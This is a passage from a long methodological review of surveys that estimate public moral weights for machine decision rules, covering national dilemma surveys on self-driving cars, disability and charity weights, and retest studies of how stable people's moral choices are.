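If a harm weight has a bias of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.02, the total error is 0.054. Doubling the sample lowers it only to 0.052. Vehovar and Čehovin found the same pattern in Slovenia, where bias dominated the error of the probability panel, and the money saved by using the panel generally could not pay for a sample large enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

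## Surveys of national and multi-country populations

The Utrecht weights come from students, and the Moral Machine's effects from visitors to a website. Other teams have put similar questions to samples meant to match a whole country. Each of these surveys covers only a few attributes, but together they help show which earlier results hold outside a campus or an online game. Two more surveys, on disease and on charity, have supplied weights for formulas already in use.

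### Swedish choices between passengers and pedestrians

*Should it stay, or swerve?*, by Habla, Kataria and colleagues, reports a spring 2017 survey that asked 1,317 Swedes how designers should program a self-driving car. The researchers invited a sample of 2,500 members of a University of Gothenburg online panel, stratified by sex, age and education. The respondents closely matched the population in age and sex, but they were somewhat more educated and their average income was about 23 percent higher.

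In the scenario, a rock falls in front of the car. If the car continues, its passengers die, and if it swerves, it kills pedestrians in the other lane. Respondents made ten choices each as impartial spectators, with one to five people on each side. The team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions.

| | Adults crossing legally | Adults crossing on red | Ten-year-olds crossing legally |
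|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that spared the pedestrians | 78% | 61% | 89% |
| Respondents who always spared the pedestrians | 53% | 36% | 66% |
| Respondents who always spared the passengers | 8% | 22% | 3% |
| Passengers' lives worth one additional pedestrian's | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
| Passengers needed to outweigh a single pedestrian | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

The last two rows come from a mixed logit with a weight for each passenger killed, a weight for each pedestrian killed and a constant for continuing straight ahead. The average respondent is indifferent between the two actions when

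passengers = (constant / passenger weight) + (pedestrian weight / passenger weight) × pedestrians

with both weights taken as positive numbers. In the first version, that is 3.33 + 1.05 × pedestrians. One additional pedestrian counts about as much as one additional passenger, but the car should not swerve at all until the passengers have a lead of more than three. A goal function that only counted lives would swerve into one pedestrian to save two passengers, which the average respondent rejected.

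The constant may reflect a dislike of swerving, a wish to protect pedestrians, or both. Habla and colleagues acknowledge that the two would produce the same answers, because swerving always killed the pedestrians. The Moral Machine varied them separately and found both preferences weak. Even its strongest national effects, added together, would lead respondents to spare the pedestrians only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent in the Swedish study. Some of that gap must come from the design, because the Swedish respondents had little else to decide on except the numbers.

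The exchange rates between lives are also less certain than they look. In the first version, 61 percent of respondents favoured the same side every time, so their answers contain almost no information about how many passengers are worth a pedestrian. The estimate of 1.05 depends mainly on the other respondents and on the model's assumptions about how weights vary between people. Habla and colleagues also fitted an ordinary logit. Dividing its coefficients gives 1.06 passengers for each additional child instead of 1.45, though the number needed to outweigh a single child barely changes, from 5.9 to 5.6. The survey is therefore good evidence that Swedes protect child pedestrians more than adult ones, but weak evidence that the extra protection grows with each child.

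Blame may also count differently for children. Habla and colleagues cite a 2010 study of rail safety by Judith Covey and others, in which people valued a victim's life about 50 percent less if the victim was to blame, except when the victim was a child. This further supports including an interaction between responsibility and age in a goal function.

Habla and colleagues tested whether a respondent's background predicted how often they saved the larger group. Sex, education, income, parenthood and car ownership made no significant difference. Neither did age, but that estimate was imprecise. Taken at face value, a 70-year-old had about 26 percent lower odds of saving the larger group than a 20-year-old, a difference that a survey of students could not detect.

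### Dividing risk on a German road

A self-driving car divides small risks between road users whenever it chooses its position in the lane, but it rarely has to choose who dies. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move it sideways in 99 steps. Moving closer to a vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision killed everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall risk. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people were in the other vehicles, whether one of those vehicles was a bicycle, and whether the participant was riding in the self-driving car.

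Participants kept the car near the middle when each neighbouring car held one person and moved it away from the fuller car when the numbers differed. When one neighbouring car held five people and the other held one, they moved an empty self-driving car about nine steps further from the fuller car than when each held one. Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

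These steps do not translate directly into a weight. Suppose the car is x steps from a vehicle with N people and 100 − x steps from one with M people, and that each step away from a vehicle multiplies the chance of hitting it by e^(−k). Expected deaths are then proportional to

N · e^(−kx) + M · e^(−k(100 − x))

which is lowest at x = 50 + ln(N/M) / (2k). With five people against one, someone who wanted to minimise expected deaths would move the car 8 steps from the middle if k were 0.1 and 40 steps if k were 0.02. Nine steps could therefore mean that participants counted every life fully or that they largely ignored the numbers. They saw the risk as red bars, which show its general shape, but an analyst would need the exact curve, and participants would have to read it correctly. Stating the risks in numbers at a few fixed positions would make the answers much easier to use in a goal function.

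Participants gave much the same answers when they were passengers themselves, although moving away from the middle increased their own risk. Earlier surveys about certain death had found that people approve of cars that sacrifice passengers to save more lives but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks. To rule out a misunderstanding, they invited some participants back, and 99 of 108 knew that the middle was safest for them. But participants faced no real risk, and Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money that participants lose if their vehicle crashes.

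The survey company Cint matched the sample, which had an upper age limit of 69, to the population by age, gender and federal state. The study's preprint, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), reports that only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered two comprehension questions correctly and could continue. The sample therefore represents, at best, the 44 percent who understood the task. This could affect the result, because when the self-driving car was empty, participants who solved a reasoning puzzle left the fuller car about three more steps of room than those who didn't. Solving the puzzle made no clear difference in the other versions. Matching by age and gender cannot correct for this, but a simpler task that more people understand would help.

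The preprint also reports that participants with an empty car left about 3.6 fewer steps of room when the fuller car was on the right. Krügel and Uhl suspect a habit from German motorways, where drivers in the left lane must move left to open a lane for emergency vehicles. The 3.6 steps are about 40 percent of the effect of going from one against one to five against one, so a survey that always put the fuller car on the same side would have got the size of that effect wrong.

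### Korean buyers and an Australian lottery

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, asked 1,032 Koreans which car they would want, rather than how a car should behave. Their choice experiment varied five attributes: whether the car protects its driver or pedestrians, who is liable for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, whether the owner can personalise the algorithm, and the price. Whom the car protects had no significant effect on its appeal. Respondents preferred cars with a lower accident probability, and cars for which the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

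Kim, Cho and colleagues conclude that consumers care more about measurable safety and clear liability than about abstract ethics. An average effect near zero can also result from two groups with opposite preferences, which may have happened here, since men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. The finding doesn't contradict the Swedish one, because a buyer may think that every car should spare pedestrians and still not pay more for one that does, especially if accidents are rare. The Swedish question is the relevant one for a goal function that applies to all cars.

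*People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues, reports a 2021 survey in Australia of 516 members of SurveyMonkey's online panel, sampled by age group. The survey presented six dilemmas and described the legal position in each. Respondents could pick a victim or have the car choose an outcome at random. The random choice was the most popular answer in five of the six dilemmas, with 47 to 58 percent of the votes. In the sixth, the car could avoid a death by seriously injuring a motorcyclist who was wearing a helmet, and only 37 percent chose the random option.

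The survey called the lottery an "Objective Decision System", which may have led more people to choose it. But the name was the same for everyone, so it does not easily explain the differences by education. In the first dilemma, where the car kills either its passenger or an innocent bystander, 62 percent of people with a high-school education chose the lottery, compared with 40 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. The gap was similar in two other dilemmas. A campus survey could therefore find that most respondents reject a lottery even if most of the country wants one.

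### The British attempt at a goal function

The British Ethical Roads project set out to apply the idea of a goal function with the public's help. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed people about a self-driving city bus. They recruited mainly through Facebook, offered a prize draw, and kept 1,502 good responses. The sample was older and more varied than a campus sample but still consisted of volunteers.

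Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 10. The team linked 28 of these to one or more of eight factors, such as legality, cost, trust and the safety of passengers. Agreement could add points to a factor or subtract them. For example, agreeing that the bus should make an emergency manoeuvre for a pedestrian, even at the risk of injuring passengers, added points to the safety of others and subtracted points from the safety of passengers. The team averaged the points to give each factor a score between −10 and 10. Trust scored highest and cost lowest, and legality scored surprisingly low.

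Fifteen people also ranked the factors at two workshops. Legality had an average rank of 3.27 out of eight, behind only the safety of others (2.93) and trust (3.00). Several participants insisted that the bus must never break the rules of the road.

The scoring method probably explains much of this disagreement. Survey respondents agreed strongly that the bus should not break a rule to avoid holding up traffic (7.68 on average), and almost as strongly that it should break one to avoid a collision (7.32). If the legality score came from these two statements alone, it would be (7.68 − 7.32)/2 = 0.18, close to zero. But people who care a good deal about the law, and more about preventing injuries, would answer this way. The scores also depend on each factor's mix of positive and negative statements. Someone who answered 5 to everything would score 5 on a factor with only positive statements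 and 0 on one with equal numbers of each.

The project therefore produced no usable weights, and Reed, Houghton and colleagues suggest using simulation studies to set the function's parameters. The more useful result is a list of "ethical red lines" with broad support. For example, the bus should not take risks to save time or money, and it should protect all road users equally. In a goal function, these would be constraints applied before the weighted sum, like the Utrecht rule about severe harm.

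In the same survey, average trust in technology companies to make safe buses fell from 6.65 among people aged 18 to 24 to 4.12 among those aged 55 to 64, then rose again. But opinions on whether the bus should protect its passengers at the expense of other road users did not differ by age or sex. A young sample would therefore overstate the public's confidence in the technology, but would not necessarily misrepresent their views on this trade-off.

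### Disability weights

The largest surveys used to set the weights of a working formula come from medicine. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. It combines illness with early death by giving every condition a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. A severe episode of depression has a weight of 0.655, so 1,000 people who spend a year in that state lose as much health as 655 years of life. Moderate hearing loss has a weight of 0.023, so the same number of people would lose the equivalent of 23 years.

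A small panel of health professionals set the first weights in the 1990s, and critics objected that so few experts should not decide for everyone. Salomon, Vos and colleagues therefore surveyed the public for *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). They interviewed 13,902 people from randomly selected households: 2,610 in a rural part of Bangladesh, 2,430 in Indonesia, 2,926 in Lima, 2,613 on the Tanzanian island of Pemba, and 3,323 by telephone across the United States. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered an open web survey. Of the web respondents, 93 percent had higher education, compared with 1 percent of those interviewed in Tanzania.

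Household respondents compared 15 pairs of people in different states of health, described briefly in plain language, and said which person in each pair was healthier. A probit model, a close relative of the logit, used the answers to place each health state on a common scale. Salomon and colleagues found that each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the results from all the surveys together, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75 and the answers were noisiest.

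Those correlations slightly overstate the agreement, because the combined data include the survey being compared, and the web survey alone supplied roughly 45 percent of the answers. Comparing the web survey directly with Tanzania avoids this overlap. The web survey had the most educated respondents and Tanzania the least, and the correlation between them was 0.89. In this case, at least, an open website produced much the same ordering as random household samples.

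But the paired comparisons only measure how bad the states are relative to one another, not how bad they are compared with death. If one country thought every illness half as bad, compared with death, as another country did, their answers could still correlate perfectly. Salomon and colleagues placed death on the scale using questions that compared programmes to save lives with programmes to prevent illness, but only one of the four versions of the web survey included them. The trade-off between illness and death therefore depends entirely on the answers of a self-selected and highly educated group, and the household surveys did not test it.

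People also agree more easily on who is healthier than on whom to save. Salomon and colleagues asked about health instead of welfare, partly because they expected judgements of health to vary less between societies. Their results are encouraging for the "physical harm" part of a goal function, where a survey must measure how much worse a severe injury is than a minor one. The results provide little evidence about responsibility, age or legality.

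In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) extended the work to Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the revised weights draw on responses from more than 60,000 people, and the Global Burden of Disease set is the most used by researchers. Some countries also have their own weights. For *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan about 231 health states.

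### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, uses moral weights to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give people money. The weights set the value of saving a life relative to, for example, doubling one person's consumption for a year. At first GiveWell's staff supplied the weights. It then commissioned the research organisation IDinsight to survey people similar to those its charities serve.

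IDinsight's *Beneficiary preferences proposal executive summary* (2019) reports that convenience sampling in villages during its pilot had produced a sample of mostly women with little religious diversity, which was one reason to run a larger and more representative survey. *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that the main survey reached 1,820 people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight asked them how much they would pay to reduce their own risk of death, and had them choose between programmes that save lives and programmes that give cash to more people.

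IDinsight's *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions* reports that respondents put more weight on saving lives than GiveWell had assumed, and more on saving young children than older children or adults. Many would not trade a life for cash, however many people received the money. In a document on its approaches to moral weights, GiveWell questions whether the results represent people's true preferences. It still raised the value it gives to saving lives in light of the survey and other work. Its 2025 grant page, *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots*, describes its current weights as partly based on the survey.

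*Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes pilots that IDinsight ran in 2025 in Kenya and the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh to test whether better methods would give more consistent answers. To check comprehension, interviewers asked respondents to explain the question in their own words (a "teach-back"). They also asked how certain respondents were of their answers, gave them time to think, and used cheap-talk scripts like the one in the organ-transplant survey. None of this made preferences more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh saving one more child. When the alternative to cash was access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to trade. IDinsight recommends keeping the 2019 method for trade-offs between lives and money.

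The refusals have a large effect on any weight. Suppose three people say that saving a life is worth 50, 100 and 300 cash transfers, and a fourth says that no number is enough. Counting the fourth answer as infinite raises the median from 100 to 200 and the mean from 150 to infinity. A survey should therefore report how many people refused and how the analyst treated their answers. The refusals persisted through teach-backs and time to think, which makes it less likely that they are mere misunderstandings.

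### Public input on language models

The closest counterparts for language models collect judgements of whole answers instead of weights. For the PRISM data set, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The participants included groups matched to the British and American populations. Those models are now obsolete, but the data link each rating to the person who gave it, so researchers can study who disagrees with whom.

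In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible replies to contentious questions. The company compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and revised some passages where people had disagreed, without using a formula to turn the rankings into changes. To get weights from such rankings, researchers would have to score every reply on attributes such as honesty or risk of harm, and then fit a choice model.

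### How far convenience samples mislead

The broader samples confirm the direction of several earlier results. Swedes, like the Utrecht students and the Moral Machine's visitors, gave less protection to people who were to blame and more to children. German participants gave more room to the car with more people in it, which is in line with the Moral Machine visitors' preference for saving more lives. A team that only needs to know whether an attribute counts for or against an action can probably learn that from a convenience sample.

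It is unclear how much the size of a weight depends on who is surveyed. None of the car studies gave the same questionnaire to students and to a national sample, so differences in the results could come from the people, the questions or the format. The disability surveys did make such a comparison and found close agreement, but on a question about health. The Australian results show that whether a majority supports a lottery can depend on education. The demographic checks in Sweden and Britain each covered only one kind of moral trade-off.

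The national samples also have gaps. The Swedish survey included no one over 75 and the German one no one over 69, and all the car surveys that describe their recruitment used online panels or social media. None of these surveys estimated weights for the severity of an injury, the seriousness of a legal breach or environmental harm, which are three of the six attributes in the Utrecht goal function. To measure the bias in those weights, a team would have to give the same choice experiment to students and to a random sample of residents during the same weeks.

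## Studies that put the same dilemmas to the same people again

Almost all the surveys described so far questioned each person only once, so they cannot show whether people would give the same answers on another day. A research group based mainly at Duke University has tested this with a different dilemma, in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People nearly always repeated their answers when the choice was easy, but when it was hard, roughly one answer in seven or eight differed from the one they usually gave.

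### Four senses of "stable"

"Stable weights" can mean four different things, and each needs its own check.

| What varies | What should stay the same | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the collected answers the analyst uses | The weights | Bootstrap or cross-validation, reporting the weights from each run |
| The day on which people answer | The answers and the weights | Retest |
| The form of the question | The weights | Random assignment to two versions |
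| The weights, within their margin of error | The machine's action | Flip-point analysis |

A bootstrap refits the weights to repeated resamples of the survey's own answers, so it cannot reveal an influence that affected all respondents on the day of the survey. If a widely reported crash had just made the public harsher on people who cross illegally, every resample would reflect that harshness. The Utrecht team's cross-validation has the same limit, and it also tracks accuracy rather than the weights.

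Flip-point analysis checks whether the plausible weights lie on both sides of the value at which the machine would change its action, such as 0.73 for harm in the example of the car and the pavement. If they all lie on one side, the machine takes the same action however wide their range is.

Noise in people's answers makes both retests and comparisons of question formats harder to interpret. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) sets out several tests of whether people's choices match the valuations they state. Each is a joint test of stable preferences and some assumption about noise. If one version of a questionnaire is more confusing, its answers will be closer to 50–50 even when people's values are the same.

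### Kidney choices over ten sessions

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. In the second study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant.

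Every session included the same six pairs of patients, shown once in the first study and twice in the second. The team swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs. It expected almost everyone to agree on three of the pairs and participants to be divided on the other three.

The measure of consistency is response stability. For scenario S and person i, it is

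RS(S, i) = (times i gave their usual answer to S) / (times i saw S)

where the usual answer is the one that person gave more often. Someone who picks patient A in 16 out of 20 presentations scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5.

The results cover people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, average stability was 99.0 to 99.6 percent on the three uncontroversial pairs and 85.8 to 87.9 percent on the controversial ones. Individual stability on the controversial pairs ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. The first study described patients more simply, and stability on its least stable pair was 89.7 percent.

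These percentages slightly overstate how consistent people are, because the formula counts each person's more frequent answer as their usual one. Someone who answers by tossing a coin every time will average about 59 percent over 20 presentations and 66 percent over six. Percentages from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not directly comparable.

Given how much individuals varied, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would have differed about a fifth of the time. This is more than the 14 percent one might expect from a stability of 86 percent, because either answer could be the unusual one.

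An earlier study that Boerstler and colleagues cite, by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), had a similar result. They asked 288 people, mostly British, about six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five, and repeated the questions about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 percent of participants switched between "should" and "should not". Judgements about such dilemmas may not be unusually unstable, since *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found them about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires on morality.

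Boerstler and colleagues found that the best predictor of stability was the gap between the two patients' total scores, calculated from the team's estimate of each person's weights. On the controversial pairs, this gap had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. Haste does not seem to cause the instability, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and still had a stability of 99 percent.

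### The larger study and its dropouts

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with eight features per patient, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. They planned five sessions of 60 pairs and repeated six pairs twice in each session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Participants were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

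Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. The analysis uses only the 404, or 29 percent of those who started. The others may well have been less careful. If the 404 departed from their usual answers 13 percent of the time and everyone else would have done so 25 percent of the time, the rate for the whole group would be about 22 percent. The team could look for signs of such a difference, because every repeated pair appeared twice in the first session, before most of the dropouts had left.

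### Comparing models from different sessions

A person can give a few inconsistent answers without changing how much they care about anything. To look for changes in the decision rule itself, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions decide 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

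where p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each model picks the patient on the left half the time, p_exp is 0.5, and agreement on 80 percent of pairs gives a model stability of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. The published measure averages this over random sets of test pairs.

Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. The level of stability is hard to interpret because a model fitted to 60 answers is imprecise, so even a perfectly consistent person would get somewhat different models from two sessions.

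Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by applying a fixed rule to the pairs participants had seen. In the second study, the rule favoured whoever had waited longer, then whoever had more dependants, and so on. The models were random forests, a flexible type of model, and the table gives the average share of all possible pairs on which two of them agreed.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
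|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

In the second study, two models of the same person differed on 20.4 percent of pairs, compared with 11.4 percent for two models of the unchanging rule. More than half of the apparent change may therefore come from fitting models to so few answers.

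Boerstler and colleagues are surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others, but their comparison understates the difference. They compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models fitted to single sessions, which contained more estimation error. If each model had used the same number of answers, the gap would probably be wider.

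Keswani and colleagues tested how instability affects prediction. They split participants at the median of each measure, which left 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together. The paper's summary gives these figures as "5-16%", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. A 16-point gap would mean, for example, an error rate of 26 percent for unstable people if the rate for stable people were 10 percent.

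Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict answers that a person reverses at random. The grouping may also be flawed, because the formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions. Someone who completed three sessions has two scores to add, while someone who completed five has four. Unless the team corrected for this, its "unstable" half contains many people who just left early.

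The evidence that unstable people kept changing their priorities is weaker than it looks. In the group that was unstable on both measures, a running total of squared changes in the features' importance had a correlation of 0.74 with the session number. This total can only rise, and it would rise even if people answered at random.

### What random reversals do to a weight

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the less harmful of two options, but 15 percent of all answers come out reversed at random. The survey will then record

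0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

so the preference appears as 71 percent, and its log-odds, which a logit model would report as the coefficient, fall from 1.39 to 0.90. A larger sample with the same error rate would only give 71 percent more precisely.

A goal function depends on the ratios between weights, and noise that affects all questions equally largely preserves these ratios. Suppose 65 percent of people prefer the more legal of two otherwise equal options. The coefficient for legality is then the log-odds of 0.62, and since the coefficient for harm is 1.39, harm has a weight of 1.39/(1.39 + 0.62), or 0.69. If 15 percent of answers to both questions are reversed, the coefficients shrink to 0.90 and 0.43, and the harm weight is 0.68. The ratios are preserved less well when a preference is very strong, because its coefficient shrinks proportionally more.

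Uneven noise is a bigger problem. Suppose people find the legality question harder and reverse 15 percent of their answers to it, but only 5 percent of their answers about harm. The coefficients are then 1.21 for harm and 0.43 for legality, which gives a harm weight of 0.74. The car in the example then mounts the pavement, although it would brake in its lane under the public's true weight of 0.69.

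Both kidney studies found more reversals on harder pairs. A logit model already allows for people being less consistent when two options are close, so this does not by itself distort the ratios. Noise beyond what closeness explains does distort them, and the larger study found signs of it. People who used more features were less consistent even after the team adjusted for how difficult each pair was for them. But the team's measure of difficulty uses each person's raw coefficients, which shrink when that person answers carelessly, so it mixes difficulty with carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to a common length.

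A retest can help to correct the shrinkage. If a share e of answers come out reversed, independently on each occasion, two answers to the same question will differ with probability

d = 2e(1 − e)

A team that observes d = 0.255 can infer that e is 0.15 and recover the true share from the observed one:

p = (p_obs − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.80

The team should do this separately for easy and hard questions. If people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, d will be too low and the correction too small.

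Noise also undermines active learning, a popular way to ask fewer questions by choosing each one to be as informative as possible given a person's earlier answers. In practice, this often means asking about near-ties, on which people are least consistent. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which active learning could do no better than random questions, or even worse, when preferences were unstable or answers noisy. It remained useful when the instability was small and the model suited the person's way of deciding.

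### Error or better judgement

A changed answer may be a mistake or an improvement. Response stability cannot distinguish the two because it ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses patient A five times, reconsiders and then chooses B five times scores 0.5, the same as someone who alternates. The order helps to distinguish a change of mind from random answers, because five As and five Bs in random order switch five times on average and have less than a 1 percent chance of switching only once.

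Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a third session to test whether changes lasted. People who had reversed a judgement between the first two sessions were more likely than others to reverse their judgement in the third, which suggests that they were wavering more than reconsidering. Only 16 percent of participants said that they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

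Keswani and colleagues found that people with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a short cut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, so studies also need to collect people's reasons.

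People can answer the same dilemma differently without having made a mistake or changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who is indifferent between two patients can pick either one on different days without changing their strategy. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict, in which a person has strong reasons on both sides, as when a trolley could spare either their mother or a thousand strangers. Forcing a conflicted person to choose may produce an arbitrary answer. In their simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

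Flanigan and Si also point out that some principles apply to a whole series of decisions. Someone who wants two groups of patients to receive equal shares of the kidneys might deliberately choose A one day and B the next. This person would appear unstable in a retest, and no set of weights for single choices could represent the principle.

### Stated and inferred importance

The 132 people who finished all five sessions of the larger kidney study scored how much each feature influenced their decisions, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues inferred each feature's importance from the participants' choices using Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, and compared the results with what people reported.

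The scores matched the choices least well among people with the most consistent answers, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The team attributes this to these people relying on very few features but naming more of them as important. The comparison may also exaggerate the mismatch. Someone who gives one feature a 3 and the other seven a 1 assigns the first feature 30 percent of the total, even if it decides nearly all of their choices. When the team used rankings and written strategies instead of scores, the mismatch did not differ significantly between people with consistent and inconsistent answers.

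Rankings themselves are not very stable. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) had 101 people rank ten life values, such as benevolence and security, and then rank them again within minutes. Among those who saw the same wording both times, the average rank correlation was 0.55, so about ten of the 45 pairs of values changed order. Values ranked in the middle changed rank most often. Of the values that people ranked sixth, 81 percent had a different rank the second time, compared with 54 percent of those ranked first.

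With best–worst scaling, the equivalent correlation was 0.82. Some of that advantage probably comes from asking about every value six times, which took people almost twice as long. Formulas that turn ranks into weights would be sensitive to this instability, particularly rank-sum, where swapping two neighbouring values in the middle of the ranking changes the weights as much as swapping two at the top.

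### From unstable people to population weights

Individual inconsistency need not make the population's weights unstable, because random errors in different people's answers largely cancel out. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9 percent of the answers to one controversial pair favoured patient A. Boerstler and colleagues warn that instability makes it difficult to be certain of this majority, but most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample. If the same 52 people had repeated all their sessions, their inconsistency alone would typically have moved the figure by about one percentage point, compared with about five for a different sample of 52 people.

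Research on other kinds of preference supports this. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, followed about 1,400 people for two years as they chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The overall pattern of choices did not change, although some individuals' choices did. Prieto-Herraez, González-Arteaga and de Andrés Calle (2020), in *Public Healthcare*, found that Spaniards' preferences about their health system were very stable between 1995 and 2018, across survey rounds with different respondents.

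Stable overall shares, however, are weak evidence of stable values. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, respondents to a choice experiment gave the same answer to a repeated question only 57.9 percent of the time, yet the share choosing each option did not differ significantly. With two main options, people who clicked at random would match their earlier answers about half the time, and their overall shares would also be steady. A report should therefore include both the overall shares and how often individuals repeated their answers.

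The randomness in people's choices can also change between rounds. *Measuring preferences for analgesic treatment for cancer pain* surveyed African-American and white patients twice, three months apart. African-American patients' choices became more random and white patients' choices became less random, which almost reversed the difference between the groups. Raw coefficients from the two rounds are therefore not comparable. Agreement between individuals' weights in the two rounds was low (0.28, where 1 is perfect). But of the patients who gave pain relief at least half of the total importance in the first round, 88 percent still ranked it first or second in the next.

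Strong moral convictions may last longer than these preferences about treatment. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that people's attitudes changed less over time when people saw them as moral, though the effect varied by topic. The weight on physical harm might therefore stay stable for longer than the weight on arrival time. But these five studies measured attitudes to single topics rather than trade-offs between two. The kidney studies report stability for each person and don't test whether the whole group's weights changed between sessions.

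### Averaging, reflection and re-surveying

If people's answers change at random between sessions, combining the sessions reduces the error. With a 15 percent chance of error each time, the majority of three answers is wrong about 6 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 3 percent. But if someone has changed their mind for good, an average describes a view they no longer hold. A survey could show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, or whether they are undecided.

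Reflection can shift people's moral judgments in a particular direction as well as remove noise. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. Asking people to reflect could therefore raise the weight on legality or responsibility. Whoever commissions the survey should decide beforehand whether it wants quick or considered answers. The team could measure the effect of the prompt to reflect by leaving it out for a random half of the sample.

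Health economists have begun to ask how long such estimates remain valid. Van der Pol, Watson and Boyers (2024) call this the estimates' "shelf life" in *Stability of Willingness to Pay*, and they questioned patients about the value of dental care four times over three years. *An Investigation of the Stability of Patients’ Treatment Preferences* ran the same choice experiment at the start and end of a clinical trial and examined both individual answers and the group's weights. A moral survey could combine these approaches by questioning a random part of its sample again after two weeks to measure noise, and then every year to look for lasting change.

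Returning to the same people also makes a change easier to detect. For two rounds whose estimates correlate at r, the standard error of the difference is

SE(w₁ − w₂) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

If each round has a standard error of 0.02, the change between two rounds has a standard error of 0.028 with separate samples, but 0.018 with the same people if their answers in the two rounds correlate at r = 0.6. With the same people, a rise in the harm weight from 0.70 to 0.75 would therefore be 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.8. A new sample each year would still be necessary, because people who answer the same dilemmas repeatedly may come to think about them differently from the rest of the public.

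## Theory on combining people's weights and on the authority of the result

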